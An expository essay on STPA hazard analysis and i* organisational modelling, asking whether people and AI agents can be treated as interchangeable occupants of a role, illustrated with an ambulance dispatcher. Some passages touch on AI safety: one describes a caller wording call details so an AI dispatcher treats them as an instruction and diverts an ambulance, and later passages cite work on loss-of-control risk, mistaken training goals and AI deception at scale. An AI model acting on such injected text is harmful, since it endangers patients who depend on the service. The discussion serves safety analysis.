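# Modelling people and AI as interchangeable agents in safety analysis

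## Agents, controllers and hazard analysis: the background

A hazard analysis is a systematic study of how a system could cause harm. Engineers do one so that they can change the system's design, procedures or management before anybody gets hurt. The system may be a machine, such as an aircraft's wheel brakes, or an organisation in which people and machines work together, such as an ambulance service. Some methods of hazard analysis describe the system as a set of roles, and give each role the same attributes whether a person or a program fills it. Such a description is a uniform model. What it leaves out matters a good deal now that software can take over whole jobs from people.

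System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) uses a uniform model. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, reports that engineers use it widely in aviation, defence and the car industry. In March 2025 the engineering body SAE International published a standard for STPA. Practitioners from more than 47 companies took five years to write it, according to Vernacchia (2025) in *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard*. The scope of the standard, *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025), includes healthcare research and the maintenance of an online map, where only data is controlled. Researchers have also begun to apply STPA to the most advanced AI systems. One of the hazards in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) is that a model's safeguards do not match its capabilities.

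Older methods, such as fault tree analysis, start from the failure of components. An analyst works out which parts could break, estimates how likely each failure is, and combines the figures into a probability of an accident. STPA also recognises that accidents can result from interactions among parts that all work as designed. Leveson and Thomas (2018), whose handbook sets out the method, give the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an example. Sensors on the lander's legs produced a false signal as the legs unfolded, the software registered it as touchdown, and the descent engines shut down 40 metres above the surface. Thomas stresses in *STPA Introduction* (2024) that every component had performed as designed. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the same point about systems that contain AI.

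### Roles and their occupants

A role is a set of duties and powers in a system, described without saying who holds them. The person, team or program that fills the role at a given time is its occupant. Analysts describe the roles first for a practical reason, which is that the analysis does most good before anybody has settled who or what will do each job. Leveson and Thomas cite an estimate from 1984 that engineers make 70 to 90 per cent of safety-related design decisions while a system is still a concept. At that stage "pilot" may be all the analyst has to go on. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping the label "pilot" whether the flying happens on board or from the ground, and they warn that a safety constraint which names a particular solution too early can make engineers overlook a better one. (Leveson also has reasons for treating people and software alike that have nothing to do with timing.)

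The most general role in STPA is the controller, which is anything that issues commands to a process and receives feedback from it. A pilot, a brake computer and a company's management can all be controllers. An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose actions and carry them out with tools, for instance by querying a database or sending a message. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for.

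An ambulance dispatcher will serve as the example. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) describes how dispatch operators in the United States gather information from the caller with a computer-aided dispatch system and pass it to the crews by radio and data terminals. A simplified dispatcher receives call details, sends or recalls ambulances, and gets reports of their locations. Either a person or an AI agent whose principal is the ambulance service might hold this role.

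The second possibility, an AI agent in charge of the ambulances, is still hypothetical. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42% of American 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI. But the 740 emergency communications professionals who answered the survey wanted it to start with routine tasks such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls, and they broadly agreed that it would never replace human staff. A regional centre in Massachusetts chose to start by phasing in AI for non-emergency calls, according to Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026).

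### The control loop

STPA takes its basic unit, the feedback control loop, from control theory. ICAO (2024), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, explains the idea with a thermostat, which senses a room's temperature and runs the heating to keep it at a target. The thermostat is the controller and the room is the controlled process. Switching the heating on is a command, which STPA calls a control action, and the temperature reading is feedback.

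A controller consists of a process model and a control algorithm. The process model is what the controller believes about the process it controls, and the control algorithm is how it uses those beliefs to choose an action. "Believes" is a technical term here and implies nothing about whether machines have minds. Leveson locates a program's process model in the variables that its algorithm uses. In a person, the process model is the mental model, and the control algorithm is decision-making, which training, procedures and past experience shape.

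Suppose a dispatcher receives the details of a call about a man who has collapsed in the street. The dispatcher's process model might already include one free ambulance two kilometres away and another that is busy. It now also includes a patient at a certain address whose life is in danger. The control algorithm might be a rule to send the nearest free ambulance to the most urgent call. The dispatcher gives the command, the ambulance sets off, and its position reports update the process model until the crew arrives. If the dispatcher is a person, the process model is in their head, supplemented by a screen. If the dispatcher is an AI agent, the process model is in the text and data that the language model works from, and the control algorithm is whatever the language model's training and written instructions together produce.

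The loop can fail at any point, and a common problem is a process model that no longer matches the world. A dispatcher who believes an ambulance is free when its crew is still with a patient may make a bad decision, even if it is sensible given that belief. Thomas takes four conditions for control from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby. A controller needs a goal, the ability to affect the system, a way to find out the system's state, and a model of the system. Even a skilled dispatcher fails the third condition without position reports from the ambulances.

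### The four steps of STPA on the dispatcher

**Losses and hazards.** The analysts begin by settling with the stakeholders which losses to prevent. A loss involves something that the stakeholders value, and it need not be a life. It might be money, a mission or a reputation. One is enough for the example:

L-1: A person dies or suffers serious injury.

A hazard is a state of the system, or a set of conditions, that will lead to a loss in the worst surroundings. For the ambulance service:

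H-1: No ambulance reaches a patient in danger of death in time [L-1].

The bracket records which loss the hazard can lead to. H-1 does not guarantee that loss, since a passer-by with a defibrillator may save the patient. H-1 also does not mention the dispatcher. Leveson and Thomas consider listing "operator is distracted" as a hazard a mistake, because it is a possible cause of a hazard, and mixing causes into the list steers analysts away from causes they have not thought of. Reversing the hazard gives the system constraint that an ambulance must arrive in time for every patient in danger of death. The service has to set a figure for "in time". A second constraint applies when prevention fails. If no ambulance is going to arrive in time, the service must detect this and do something else for the patient.

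Next the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of the control loops and how they fit together. Controllers with more authority are placed higher, so commands run down the diagram and feedback runs up. Managers of the dispatch centre are at the top and set procedures for the dispatcher, who commands the ambulance crews, who control their vehicles and the patient's care. A crew is therefore both a controlled process, commanded by the dispatcher, and a controller. Call details come in from the side because they are neither commands nor feedback.

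A command arrow does not imply that the command will be obeyed, and a crew may have good reason to refuse. A message that provokes a response is not necessarily a command. In Leveson and Thomas's example, air traffic control has to react when a pilot declares an emergency, but the pilot has no authority over the controllers, so the declaration is feedback. A crew's call for a second ambulance is feedback for the same reason.

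Analysts can also use the diagram to find missing information by working from each duty to the beliefs it requires, and then to the feedback that would support those beliefs. The dispatcher's duty to send the nearest free ambulance requires knowing which ambulances are near and which are free. A position report shows only which are near, so the reports must also include the crew's status.

**Unsafe control actions.** An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard in some context because it is given, withheld, mistimed or wrongly prolonged. Leveson and Thomas describe these four types as provably complete. For each command, the analysts look for contexts in which each type would lead to a hazard. One example of each type follows for the dispatcher, where T is a time limit the service sets.

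| Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Withheld | UCA-1: Dispatcher does not send an ambulance when a patient is in danger of death and an ambulance is free [H-1] |
| Given | UCA-2: Dispatcher recalls an ambulance when it is on its way to a patient in danger of death and no other can arrive in time [H-1] |
| Mistimed | UCA-3: Dispatcher sends an ambulance more than T minutes after receiving the details of a patient in danger of death [H-1] |
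| Wrongly prolonged | UCA-4: Dispatcher keeps an ambulance assigned to a call that no longer needs it while a patient in danger of death has no ambulance [H-1] |

Each entry has five parts. In UCA-1 they are the source (the dispatcher), the type (does not give), the command (send an ambulance), the context (a patient in danger of death and a free ambulance) and the link to the hazard. The context matters most, because designers would leave out a command that was unsafe in every context. Recalling an ambulance, for example, is normal and useful when the caller rings back to say that the patient is fine.

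The last type applies only to commands that have a duration. UCA-4 fits it if sending an ambulance creates an assignment that lasts until the dispatcher ends it. An analyst who instead treats "send" and "recall" as two momentary commands would record the same problem as a recall that comes too late. Leveson and Thomas show with an aircraft's brakes that the analysis covers the same cases either way. The "given" type includes commands of the wrong size, such as sending only one ambulance to a coach crash.

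Replacing "Dispatcher" with "the person on the night shift" or "the AI agent" in all four rows of the table would not change the command, the context or the link to H-1 in any row. This is because the context must give the true state of the world, not the controller's belief about it. For example, an entry about a brake controller should not say "when it incorrectly believes the aircraft is landing", because a false belief is a cause, and the analysis deals with causes later. The rule therefore excludes from the table exactly those matters in which a person and a program might differ.

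Leveson and Thomas print a table for an automatic brake and another in the same format for the flight crew, and remark that "humans are treated in the same way as other types of system components". For both, analysts then invert each unsafe control action to get a constraint on the controller. UCA-1, for example, becomes a duty to send an ambulance when one is free and a patient is in danger of death. The templates that Thomas uses have the same sentence form for automated controllers and human operators. The only difference is that the sentence for an automated controller goes into a software requirement and the one for a human operator into an operating procedure.

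**Loss scenarios.** The last step is to identify loss scenarios, which describe the causes that could lead to an unsafe control action or a hazard. Some explain why a controller would give an unsafe command. Others explain how a safe command could fail on its way to the process or have no effect there, as when the dispatcher sends an ambulance but the radio message is lost.

This step again considers who or what fills the controller's role. In one of Leveson and Thomas's scenarios, an automatic brake does not act on landing because the wheel-speed signal briefly drops to zero during a skid, and the controller's process model then shows the aircraft as stopped. In another, a flight crew leaves a faulty brake unit switched on because the operating procedures do not tell them to switch it off. To cover security as well as accidents, the analysts also consider how an adversary could forge, alter,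 block or intercept the information and commands in the loop. Practitioners are still revising this step, and Vernacchia points to a new way of building scenarios that Thomas introduced in 2024. For the dispatcher, the scenarios would include an out-of-date position report.

### Three differences between occupants

A person and an AI agent can take the same unsafe control action for different reasons, and they may face different consequences for it.

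A party is accountable when it must explain its conduct to another party that can judge it and impose consequences. If a patient dies after a recall, an inquiry can question a human dispatcher, and the service can dismiss that person. If the dispatcher is an AI agent, the inquiry might have to question someone at the service or the software's vendor instead.

An occupant's fallibility covers how prone it is to error, what kinds of error it makes, and whether several occupants are likely to make the same error together. A tired dispatcher might misjudge one call near the end of a night shift, while copies of one AI agent might misjudge every call in which the caller describes a symptom in a certain way.

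Manipulability is how easily someone can use false or crafted information to make the occupant of a role act against the role's purpose. A malicious caller might divert an ambulance from a dying patient by lying to a human or AI dispatcher. With an AI dispatcher, the caller might also do this by wording the call details so that the AI treats them as an instruction.

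## The argument for one control loop for people and software

Nancy Leveson's reasons for giving people and software the same control loop come from STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), her theory of how accidents happen. She derived the hazard analysis STPA from it. STAMP treats safety as a control problem. Leveson and Thomas explain that a system must stay within certain limits, and that an accident happens when nothing enforces one of them.

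Leveson and Thomas use a country's airspace as an example. If every airline flew at the times and on the routes that suited it best, too many aircraft might try to land at Chicago at five in the afternoon, even though no airline had broken a rule and no aircraft was faulty. Safe separation is an emergent property, meaning that it depends on how the parts of the system interact and not on the condition of any one part, so something above those parts has to enforce it. They count many things as control in this sense, including air traffic control, interlocks, maintenance procedures, the courts and insurance.

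Because control is defined this broadly, an analyst must find out the same things about every controller: which limit it enforces, what commands it gives and what information it acts on. The argument requires only that both people and computers can keep a system, such as an aircraft or an ambulance service, within a limit or fail to. It doesn't require people to resemble computers.

### Accidents in which no part has failed

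The accidents that best support using one control loop for people and software are those in which a person and a machine each did something reasonable. In 2012 a Tupolev aircraft touched down in Moscow so softly, and in such a crosswind, that the switches which detect weight on the wheels did not respond. Thrust reversers slow an aircraft after landing but are dangerous in the air, so a lock kept them shut without that signal. The pilots were short of runway and expected the reversers to deploy as they always had, so they called for high engine power, which would have stopped the aircraft sooner with the reversers open. With the reversers shut, the engines drove it forward into a highway embankment.

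Someone who examined only the lock, or only the pilots, would have found little to correct. The pilots gave the right command for the state they believed the aircraft was in. In STPA's terms, their process model was wrong because of another controller's logic.

Leveson and Thomas describe a similar case, in which a Navy pilot followed a test plan, aimed at the aircraft ahead and tried to fire a dummy missile. Apparently nobody knew that the software would substitute a different missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna was in the dummy missile's path, so the software fired a live one.

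The engineering could be said to have failed in both cases. Leveson and Thomas would agree, since they trace such accidents to flaws in the design of the system as a whole. The dispute is therefore partly about what counts as a failure. Every part of the Navy aircraft met its requirements, so something failed only if a bad requirement counts as a failure. This wider definition does not help an analyst who works from a list of parts and their failure rates, because nobody can look up how often a requirement is missing.

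### The operator as a probability

Older methods often leave the operator out. Thornberry (2014) complains in *Extending the human controller methodology in Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)* that when these methods do include the operator, they represent them as an estimated or calculated probability of failure. Leveson and Thomas object that the arithmetic behind such probabilities suits neither people nor software.

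The arithmetic is simple. If an accident needs two events, A and B, its probability is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A),

where P(B | A) is the probability of B once A has happened. Analysts who treat the parts of a system as independent replace P(B | A) with plain P(B). Take A to be the reversers staying shut and B to be the pilots applying high power in spite of it. Suppose, with invented figures, that A happens on one landing in 10,000 and that an analyst puts this "pilot error" at one in 1,000. The product is one in 10 million. But the pilots in Moscow applied power because that is what pilots do when they expect reversers, so once A had happened, B was close to certain. The answer should be nearer one in 10,000. An analyst can of course correct the sum by hand, but only after noticing how the two events are connected, and that is the hard part.

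Software does not fail at random either. A program with a missing case does the same wrong thing every time that case comes up. Leveson and Thomas therefore doubt aviation requirements such as limiting "loss of all wheel braking" to fewer than five in 10 million landings or rejected take-offs. They think such figures made sense when brakes were almost entirely hardware with known failure rates. The figures can mislead even for hardware. One manufacturer calculated that the cells of its aircraft batteries would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

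The argument establishes that a designer cannot tell what to change from a probability of human error, even an accurate one. It does not prove that STPA does better than the older methods. Leveson and Thomas report that in many comparisons STPA found every causal scenario the older methods found, and others, at lower cost. But they developed STPA, and the evidence they cite is mainly presentations at their own workshops.

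### Where an inquiry stops

A flight simulator at the University of Graz had the same rudder pedals as the real aircraft, but they kept breaking. Ioana Koglbauer, who supplied the example to Leveson and Thomas, attributed the breakages to the simulator's software. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it comes to a halt, and the software did not reproduce the dip. The pilots had no sign that they had stopped, so they kept braking, and harder than they needed to. The remedy was to improve the software rather than punish the pilots, retrain them, or buy stronger pedals.

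Calling the broken pedals "pilot error" would have been true in some sense, but useless. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) describes a more alarming case from a missile defence system. The system treated a radar track as inactive when any of three criteria applied, and operators could switch each criterion off. The designers had not considered that an operator might switch off all three. No track would then ever become inactive, and an accidental "weapons free" command would immediately send the order to fire to the launch station, even with no threat in view. Leveson advises fixing the software rather than warning operators not to do this, because a design that depends on people never making mistakes is almost certain to produce accidents.

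Specialists in human error have made a similar shift. The 2021 review *State of science evolving perspectives on human error* concludes that the field must look beyond the individual's error to the failure of systems.

Blaming an accident on the agent's mistake can end an inquiry too early, whether the agent is a person or an AI. Suppose a dispatcher recalls an ambulance from a dying patient because the screen wrongly shows the call as closed. If the inquiry concludes "dispatcher error", the fault in the screen data remains. The same happens if the dispatcher is an AI agent and the inquiry concludes "the model made a mistake". Control-loop analysis requires investigators to explain why the dispatcher believed the call was closed, and in both cases the explanation might be the same faulty screen data.

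### The crew and the brake computer side by side

Leveson and Thomas treat people and machines equally in their tables for an aircraft's wheel brakes. A computer can brake automatically on landing, and the crew can switch the computer off. The two controllers have different commands, but their unsafe control actions fall into the same four types.

| Type | Brake computer: "brake" | Flight crew: "power off the brake computer" |
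|---|---|---|
| Withheld | Does not brake after touchdown although the crew has armed it | Do not power it off when the wheel brakes behave abnormally |
| Given | Brakes during a normal take-off | Power it off when the aircraft needs its anti-skid function and the brakes are working normally |
| Mistimed | Brakes too long after touchdown | Power it off before automatic braking or anti-skid has finished |
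| Wrongly prolonged or cut short | Stops braking before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed | Not applicable, because the command has no duration |

The shared format helps when one reads across the columns. If the computer brakes during take-off, the crew must power it off. An alert crew might do so in time, but the computer's entry stays in the table because STPA considers the worst case and doesn't rely on either controller to catch the other's errors. A fault tree might include the crew's intervention as a small number that makes the computer's fault look tolerable.

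The format is less useful for explaining causes. For both kinds of controller, Leveson and Thomas trace a bad control algorithm to a flawed specification, a flawed implementation, or a decline over time. These categories suit a brake computer better than a captain, who has no specification unless one counts the operating manual, and whose judgement is hard to describe as an implementation of it.

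### Where Leveson stops

Some years earlier, in section 8.5 of *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson had herself limited equal treatment of people and automated components to step 1 of STPA. Her step 1 is the search for unsafe control actions, which the later handbook makes the third of four steps. She writes that the search for causes is far more complicated for a human controller than for a machine, or even for a program, whose algorithm "is known and can be evaluated".

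The 2011 account of the uniform model does not treat people and software as interchangeable throughout the analysis, and it gives several differences between them. But it describes software such as cruise control, and an AI agent does not always differ from people in the same ways.

A person who supervises automation needs two process models, one of the process itself and one of the automation. Leveson argues that supervising a computer does not reduce the training a person needs, because the job nearly always demands more skill and knowledge than before. The automation's control algorithm must be one that a person can learn and understand, and the supervisor will make more errors if its behaviour is inconsistent or needlessly complex. A supervisor who must detect faulty automation also needs information directly from the sensors, because the automation's reports may be based on an incorrect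 process model.

All this is true, but it concerns the supervisor's position more than whether the supervisor is a person or a program. If dispatch software recommends an ambulance for each call and a dispatcher accepts or overrides the choice, the dispatcher needs a model of where the ambulances are and a model of how the software chooses among them. The software might, for example, measure distance in a straight line and ignore the river. An AI agent in the dispatcher's position would need both models too, and without the model of the software it would send an ambulance to the wrong bank. The difference between person and program matters again when the automation is an AI agent and a person supervises it. Leveson's demand for learnable, consistent behaviour is then much harder to meet than with cruise control.

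**Changing the control algorithm.** Automated systems, Leveson writes, have "basically static control algorithms", apart from periodic updates, while people change theirs in response to feedback and new goals. She takes the point and the example from John Thomas. A simple cruise control might set the throttle by a rule such as

throttle = K × (desired speed − actual speed),

with K fixed by the designer's assumptions about the car and the road. A driver has a rule of some kind too, but drops it on ice, or when late for an appointment. Drivers also experiment. Somebody who picks up a rental car may try the brakes before joining the highway, and what they learn changes how they drive. Leveson regards some unsuccessful actions as a natural part of this search for a better way to do the job.

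An AI agent fits neither description well. Its weights, the numbers that training has set inside the language model, usually stay the same until the developer installs an update, and in that narrow sense it is as static as the cruise control. One can write its behaviour as P(a | c; w), the probability of an action a given the weights w and the context c, where c is all the text and data the model is given. Over a night shift w stays fixed, but c changes with every call because it contains the standing instructions, the calls so far, the results of earlier tool use and often the agent's own notes. The analyst wants to know how the agent's commands depend on the state of the patients and the ambulances, and that relation can change even when w does not. After three hoax calls in a row, an AI dispatcher might respond more slowly to the fourth call, as a person might. A new sentence in its instructions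 about saving fuel might also slow its response.

People and AI agents still differ in what they retain between shifts. A person who learns something from a bad night remembers it the next day, but an AI agent that starts each shift with an empty context loses it unless somebody has built it a memory. An analyst would need to find out what carries over from one shift to the next, a question that hardly arises with cruise control and has a fairly obvious answer for people.

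**Knowing the algorithm.** Leveson's remark about software contains two claims, and only one of them still holds for an AI agent. The algorithm is no longer known in the sense that matters, because a developer can read every line of the code and print every weight without finding a rule about when to recall an ambulance. Barrett and colleagues observe in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that people and AI systems are both "grown" and both use very large neural networks that nobody can easily read.

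The claim that the algorithm can be evaluated is partly right. A dispatch service could run an AI agent through 10,000 simulated calls overnight, or replay a single call with one word changed to see whether the command changes. It couldn't do this with a human dispatcher, who gets tired and remembers the previous version of the call. But these tests show only how the agent behaves on the calls they include. Barrett and colleagues describe a controller who is mistaken about the goal an AI was trained for. The developers trained it for a slightly different goal, and the controller's tests include no case in which the two goals lead to different behaviour.

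Leveson concludes from the differences she describes that engineers should use what they learn about the worst human behaviour to redesign everything around the person. They cannot redesign people, and training does only so much. This seems to be good advice for AI agents too. A developer can retrain an agent or rewrite its instructions, but because there is no explicit rule to edit, it is hard to be sure what else has changed. It may be safer to have the dispatch software stop any dispatcher, human or AI, from recalling an ambulance from a life-threatening emergency until another is on its way.

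### Extending the analysis of human controllers

Leveson ended her section on people by calling for better tools, and two of her students at MIT tried to supply them.

Thornberry added two categories of cause to the existing analysis of human controllers, for a total of five. One is the flawed detection and interpretation of feedback. The other is the inappropriate affordance of an action. An affordance, a term from ecological psychology, is an action that the surroundings make available to somebody. For example, a dispatcher's screen that puts "recall" next to "send" and requires no confirmation makes a recall too easy. Thornberry also reorganised three of the five categories around process states, the facts about the process that determine whether a command is safe. He then extended an earlier STPA of a proposed airspace manoeuvre, the In-Trail Procedure, and found further causal factors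 and new instances of unsafe control actions.

Thornberry maintains that the method, once organised around process states, applies equally well to an automated controller. An AI agent can misread a message, and it can have a tool with a misleading name, which is a kind of affordance. The claim may have seemed less plausible for the automation of 2014, since cruise control does not misread messages. Categories that began in psychology may fit language models better than those engineers wrote for software.

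In *Engineering for humans*, France (2017) argued that STPA gave little guidance on why people behave as they do, and that no earlier attempt to add it had been widely accepted. Her extension of STPA is meant for industry, and for conversations between human-factors specialists and other engineers. It divides the human controller into three parts. The first is the process model, which contains the person's beliefs about the state of the process, how the process behaves, and the environment. The second covers how the person updates those beliefs, and the third covers how they choose an action based on their beliefs and goals.

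Green, Vernacchia and colleagues (2016) demonstrate the analysis in *STPA Applied to Automotive Automated Parking Assist*, a joint study by General Motors and MIT in which France took part. They begin with an unsafe control action: the driver does not brake when the car is parking itself and the computer does not react to an obstacle. Next they list the driver's relevant beliefs, such as whether the parking system is on, and consider how each could be false. The driver may think the system is on when it is off. Then they ask how the false belief could have arisen. The system may have switched itself off without the driver noticing, or the driver may have noticed a change and not understood it.

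The last part of the analysis deals with drivers who do not brake even though their beliefs are all correct. They know that the system is on, that there is an obstacle and that the computer has not reacted. They may not know that the brake pedal works during automatic parking, they may decide to switch the system off instead, or they may be giving the computer another second. An analyst whose only category was "false process model" would miss all of these explanations. Green and colleagues also allow for a driver who is aware of not knowing whether a pedestrian is in the way. This differs from a false belief because it may prompt the driver to look.

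They applied the method to four designs with increasing automation. At Level 1 the computer only steers. At Level 2a it also brakes, at Level 2b it also shifts gear and accelerates, and at Level 3 it detects and responds to objects and events as well. They counted the unsafe control actions at each level.

| | Level 1 | Level 2a | Level 2b | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 42 | 41 | 38 | 44 |
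| Parking computer | 5 | 13 | 28 | 28 |
| Total | 47 | 54 | 66 | 72 |

The number of unsafe control actions listed for the driver barely changed as the computer took over more of the driving, and it was highest for the most automated design. Some of the actions themselves were different. The two most automated designs shared 32 of them, so 12 of the 44 at Level 3 were absent at Level 2b. These counts do not show that Level 3 is the most dangerous, because they are not weighted by likelihood or harm, and a different team might divide the same commands more finely. They do suggest that handing tasks to a computer changes the ways a person can go wrong without much reducing their number.

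In *Engineering for Humans*, France and Thomas (2017) applied the extension to a harder case, the pilots' control of the aircraft's pitch in scenarios from the Air France 447 accident. They wanted to understand why an unsafe action can look appropriate to the person taking it.

The extension has a limit that matters for AI agents. *A Hazard Analysis Approach for Automated Driving Shared Control* (2024) points out that it puts the human at the top of the control structure, which suits a person who supervises automation better than one who shares the controls with it. Like any addition to STPA, the extension also takes time to learn. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) reports that a more formal procedure for building scenarios is more rigorous and repeatable and often catches previously unknown flaws, but its extra steps and rules take longer to teach.

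### STPA applied to AI systems

Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, find that practitioners who build machine learning into software seldom try to anticipate hazards, whether with STPA or older methods. Researchers have therefore had to supply the test cases.

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to three systems: a linear model to warn doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a learning algorithm that sets insulin doses in an artificial pancreas, and a group of text-to-image tools that artists use for storyboards. They drew nine control structures, using material from developers, a published paper, and interviews and a workshop with artists and other experts.

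Rismani and colleagues' most useful finding for the uniform model is that an AI system's place in the control structure can change. The sepsis warning was nominally advice, and the doctor made the decision. But if the hospital required doctors to act on it, the warning constrained what they could do and became, in effect, a controller, even though the software had not changed. The same could happen in a dispatch centre. A program that suggests ambulances is an adviser as long as the dispatcher can ignore it. Once a manager demands a written justification for every departure from its suggestions, some of the dispatcher's power passes to the program, and the control diagram is out of date. The researchers therefore tell analysts to draw control relations as dependent on context.

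They also found that the search for unsafe control actions needed only minimal changes for AI. The search for causes needed a new class of loss scenario, in which retraining, updates or wider use change what a system can do faster than the safeguards around it change. Leveson drew a similar line for people, using the shared format for commands but finding it inadequate for causes. The findings offer modest support because they rest on three cases and largely on one analyst's work. None of the three was an AI agent of the kind that might run a dispatch desk, although the insulin algorithm did act as a controller without a person in the loop. Rismani and colleagues also concede that a diagram of commands and feedback captures collaboration and social influence poorly, which would matter wherever a dispatcher and an AI agent decide a difficult call together.

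Barrett and colleagues come closest to putting an AI agent in the controller's role, but they limit their analysis to human controllers. They define the process model for both kinds of controller as an understanding of the process, which a person gets from education and experience and an AI gets from training and later fine-tuning. In their analysis, the AI is part of the controlled process, and their scope excludes both automated AI controllers and human controllers who use AI to help them.

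Within those limits, Barrett and colleagues show several ways a person's model of an AI can go wrong. The person may underestimate the AI, so that the safeguards suit a weaker system, or overestimate it and rely on it for work it cannot do. Conditions may drift away from those the AI was trained in without anybody noticing. Even a correct model may not be enough if the AI acts faster than the person can respond. These are Leveson's worries about the supervisor's second model, applied to a process that might also model its supervisor. Barrett and colleagues also caution that AI may differ from people in its speed and in the scale on which it could deceive, so they do not conclude from the similarities that the two are the same.

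Their definition of an AI's process model would need some repair before anyone could use it on a dispatcher, because it places the model in what the AI has learned from training. An AI dispatcher's belief that Ambulance 4 is free tonight comes from the position and status reports in its context. France's division of the process model helps here. Beliefs about the state of the process come mostly from the context, while beliefs about how the process behaves, such as how long a crew usually needs at the hospital, may come from training, written instructions or both. If an AI dispatcher recalls the wrong ambulance, the analyst has to find out which kind of belief was false. A late status report and a wrong idea of how long crews spend at the hospital need different fixes, and retraining could help only with the second.

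## The argument for one kind of actor in models of organisations

Leveson modelled people and software with the same control loop to explain accidents. Researchers in requirements engineering reached a similar position through a more everyday problem. Requirements engineering is the work of finding out what a planned system has to do, and for whom, before anyone builds or buys it. An ambulance service that wants new dispatch software, for example, has to decide how much of the dispatcher's job to hand over. The service can't easily compare the options if its description of the job already assigns one part to a person and another to a program.

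Eric Yu, of the University of Toronto, designed a modelling language called i* (also written iStar). It represents an organisation as a network of actors that have goals, carry out tasks and use resources. An actor can be a patient, a hospital or a computer program. In *Agent-Oriented Modelling*, Yu argues that introducing a new system redistributes tasks and responsibilities among people, hardware, software and departments, so the model must be able to represent all of them.

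### Actors who depend on one another

Each link in an i* diagram is a dependency, in which one actor, the depender, relies on another, the dependee, for something it needs to reach a goal. Yu distinguishes four types by how much they let the dependee decide. In a goal dependency, the dependee has to bring about some state of affairs and may choose how. In a task dependency, the depender has already decided how the work should be done, and the dependee carries it out within those limits. In a resource dependency, the dependee supplies an object or information, and the analyst assumes nothing remains to be decided. In a softgoal dependency, the goal has no precise test of success, such as making a treatment plan "flexible", and the depender judges whether the result is good enough.

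A small diagram for the ambulance service might have four actors and five dependencies.

| Depender | Dependee | What the depender needs | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller | Dispatcher | An ambulance reaches the patient in time | Goal |
| Dispatcher | Caller | The address and the symptoms | Resource |
| Dispatcher | Crew | The patient gets treatment | Goal |
| Crew | Dispatcher | A fair share of the work | Softgoal |
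| Manager | Dispatcher | Sort calls by the written procedure | Task |

The caller doesn't mind which ambulance comes. How the dispatcher sorts the calls matters a lot to the manager, who has written the method down. The crew judge whether the work is shared fairly, and they may judge it differently in December.

In the STPA control structure, call details came in from the side and the crew took orders from above. In this diagram, the caller is an actor, with more to lose than anyone except the patient, and the crew and the dispatcher rely on each other. The diagram also shows who suffers if someone they rely on fails, which a diagram of commands and feedback doesn't.

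Yu gives three ways to judge whether a dependency is safe to rely on. A dependency is enforceable if the dependee needs something from the depender in return. Assurance comes from other dependencies that make the dependee more likely to deliver, and insurance is a back-up. The caller has almost no way to enforce anything, because the dispatcher needs nothing more from them after getting the address. The caller has some assurance, since the manager also relies on the dispatcher to do the job properly. Their insurance may be a neighbour with a car.

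An AI agent could replace the human dispatcher without changing any row of the table. But the caller's assurance rested on the manager's hold over the dispatcher, which came partly from the dispatcher's need for a salary and a decent reference. That dependency belongs to the person in the job, so it disappears when an AI agent takes over. The service also gains a new dependency, on the vendor that keeps the language model running.

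Yu uses "agent" for whatever occupies a role, whether human, hardware, software or a mixture, and "position" for a set of roles that one agent typically holds. The salary and the vendor's contract are attached to the agent, and the five rows to the role.

### Comparing ways of dividing the work

In *Agent Orientation as a Modelling Paradigm*, Yu describes a case where software takes over part of a person's job. Without software, somebody who wants to hold a meeting collects each participant's possible dates, proposes one, gets everybody's agreement and hopes that people turn up. With a scheduling program, they hand over the search for a date, which is a goal dependency because they don't care how the program does it. The program in turn depends on them to enter the range of dates by a fixed procedure, which is a task dependency and takes away some of their freedom.

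The organiser still depends on the participants to attend, and still wants assurance from the important ones, because the organiser, unlike the program, has a stake in the meeting. An analyst who drew only the messages would see the program exchanging dates with everybody and could easily conclude that it had taken over the organiser's whole role. An analyst could make the same mistake about a dispatch centre where an AI agent sends the ambulances. The managers may have delegated that task, but they still need the patients to be reached.

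A second kind of i* diagram shows the alternatives each actor has for reaching a goal and how each alternative affects the actor's softgoals. Yu marks arranging meetings manually as bad for speed and effort. An ambulance service might compare three arrangements: a person sends every ambulance, a program proposes one and a person confirms it, or an AI agent sends them and a person handles complaints. The service could record that the last arrangement probably helps with speed but may make it harder to explain a decision to a bereaved family. These marks are the analyst's judgements, so the diagram shows the trade-off but doesn't measure it. The trade-off would not be visible if people and programs appeared in separate diagrams with different vocabularies.

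Tropos, a method for developing software, uses Yu's notions from the first interviews through to the code. Its actors have goals, plans, resources, beliefs and capabilities, and they depend on one another as in i*. Bresciani, Perini and colleagues (2004), in *Tropos*, argue that using the same notions for people and programs avoids the need to translate between them. An analyst may learn what the users want and why, but the usual design notations can't represent wants, so the analyst has to convert them into classes and methods. If the program is meant to pursue goals, a programmer later has to put the goals back. They argue that with one vocabulary throughout, the gap between what the system must do and why, and what its users must do and why, is "reduced to a minimum".

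Their example is a website of cultural information for the government of Trentino, in northern Italy. A citizen has the goal of getting cultural information, and can do so by visiting places such as museums or by going online. Going online means using the new system, so the citizen depends on the government for a system that is available and usable. The analyst has moved from the citizen's goal to a requirement on the software without changing notation.

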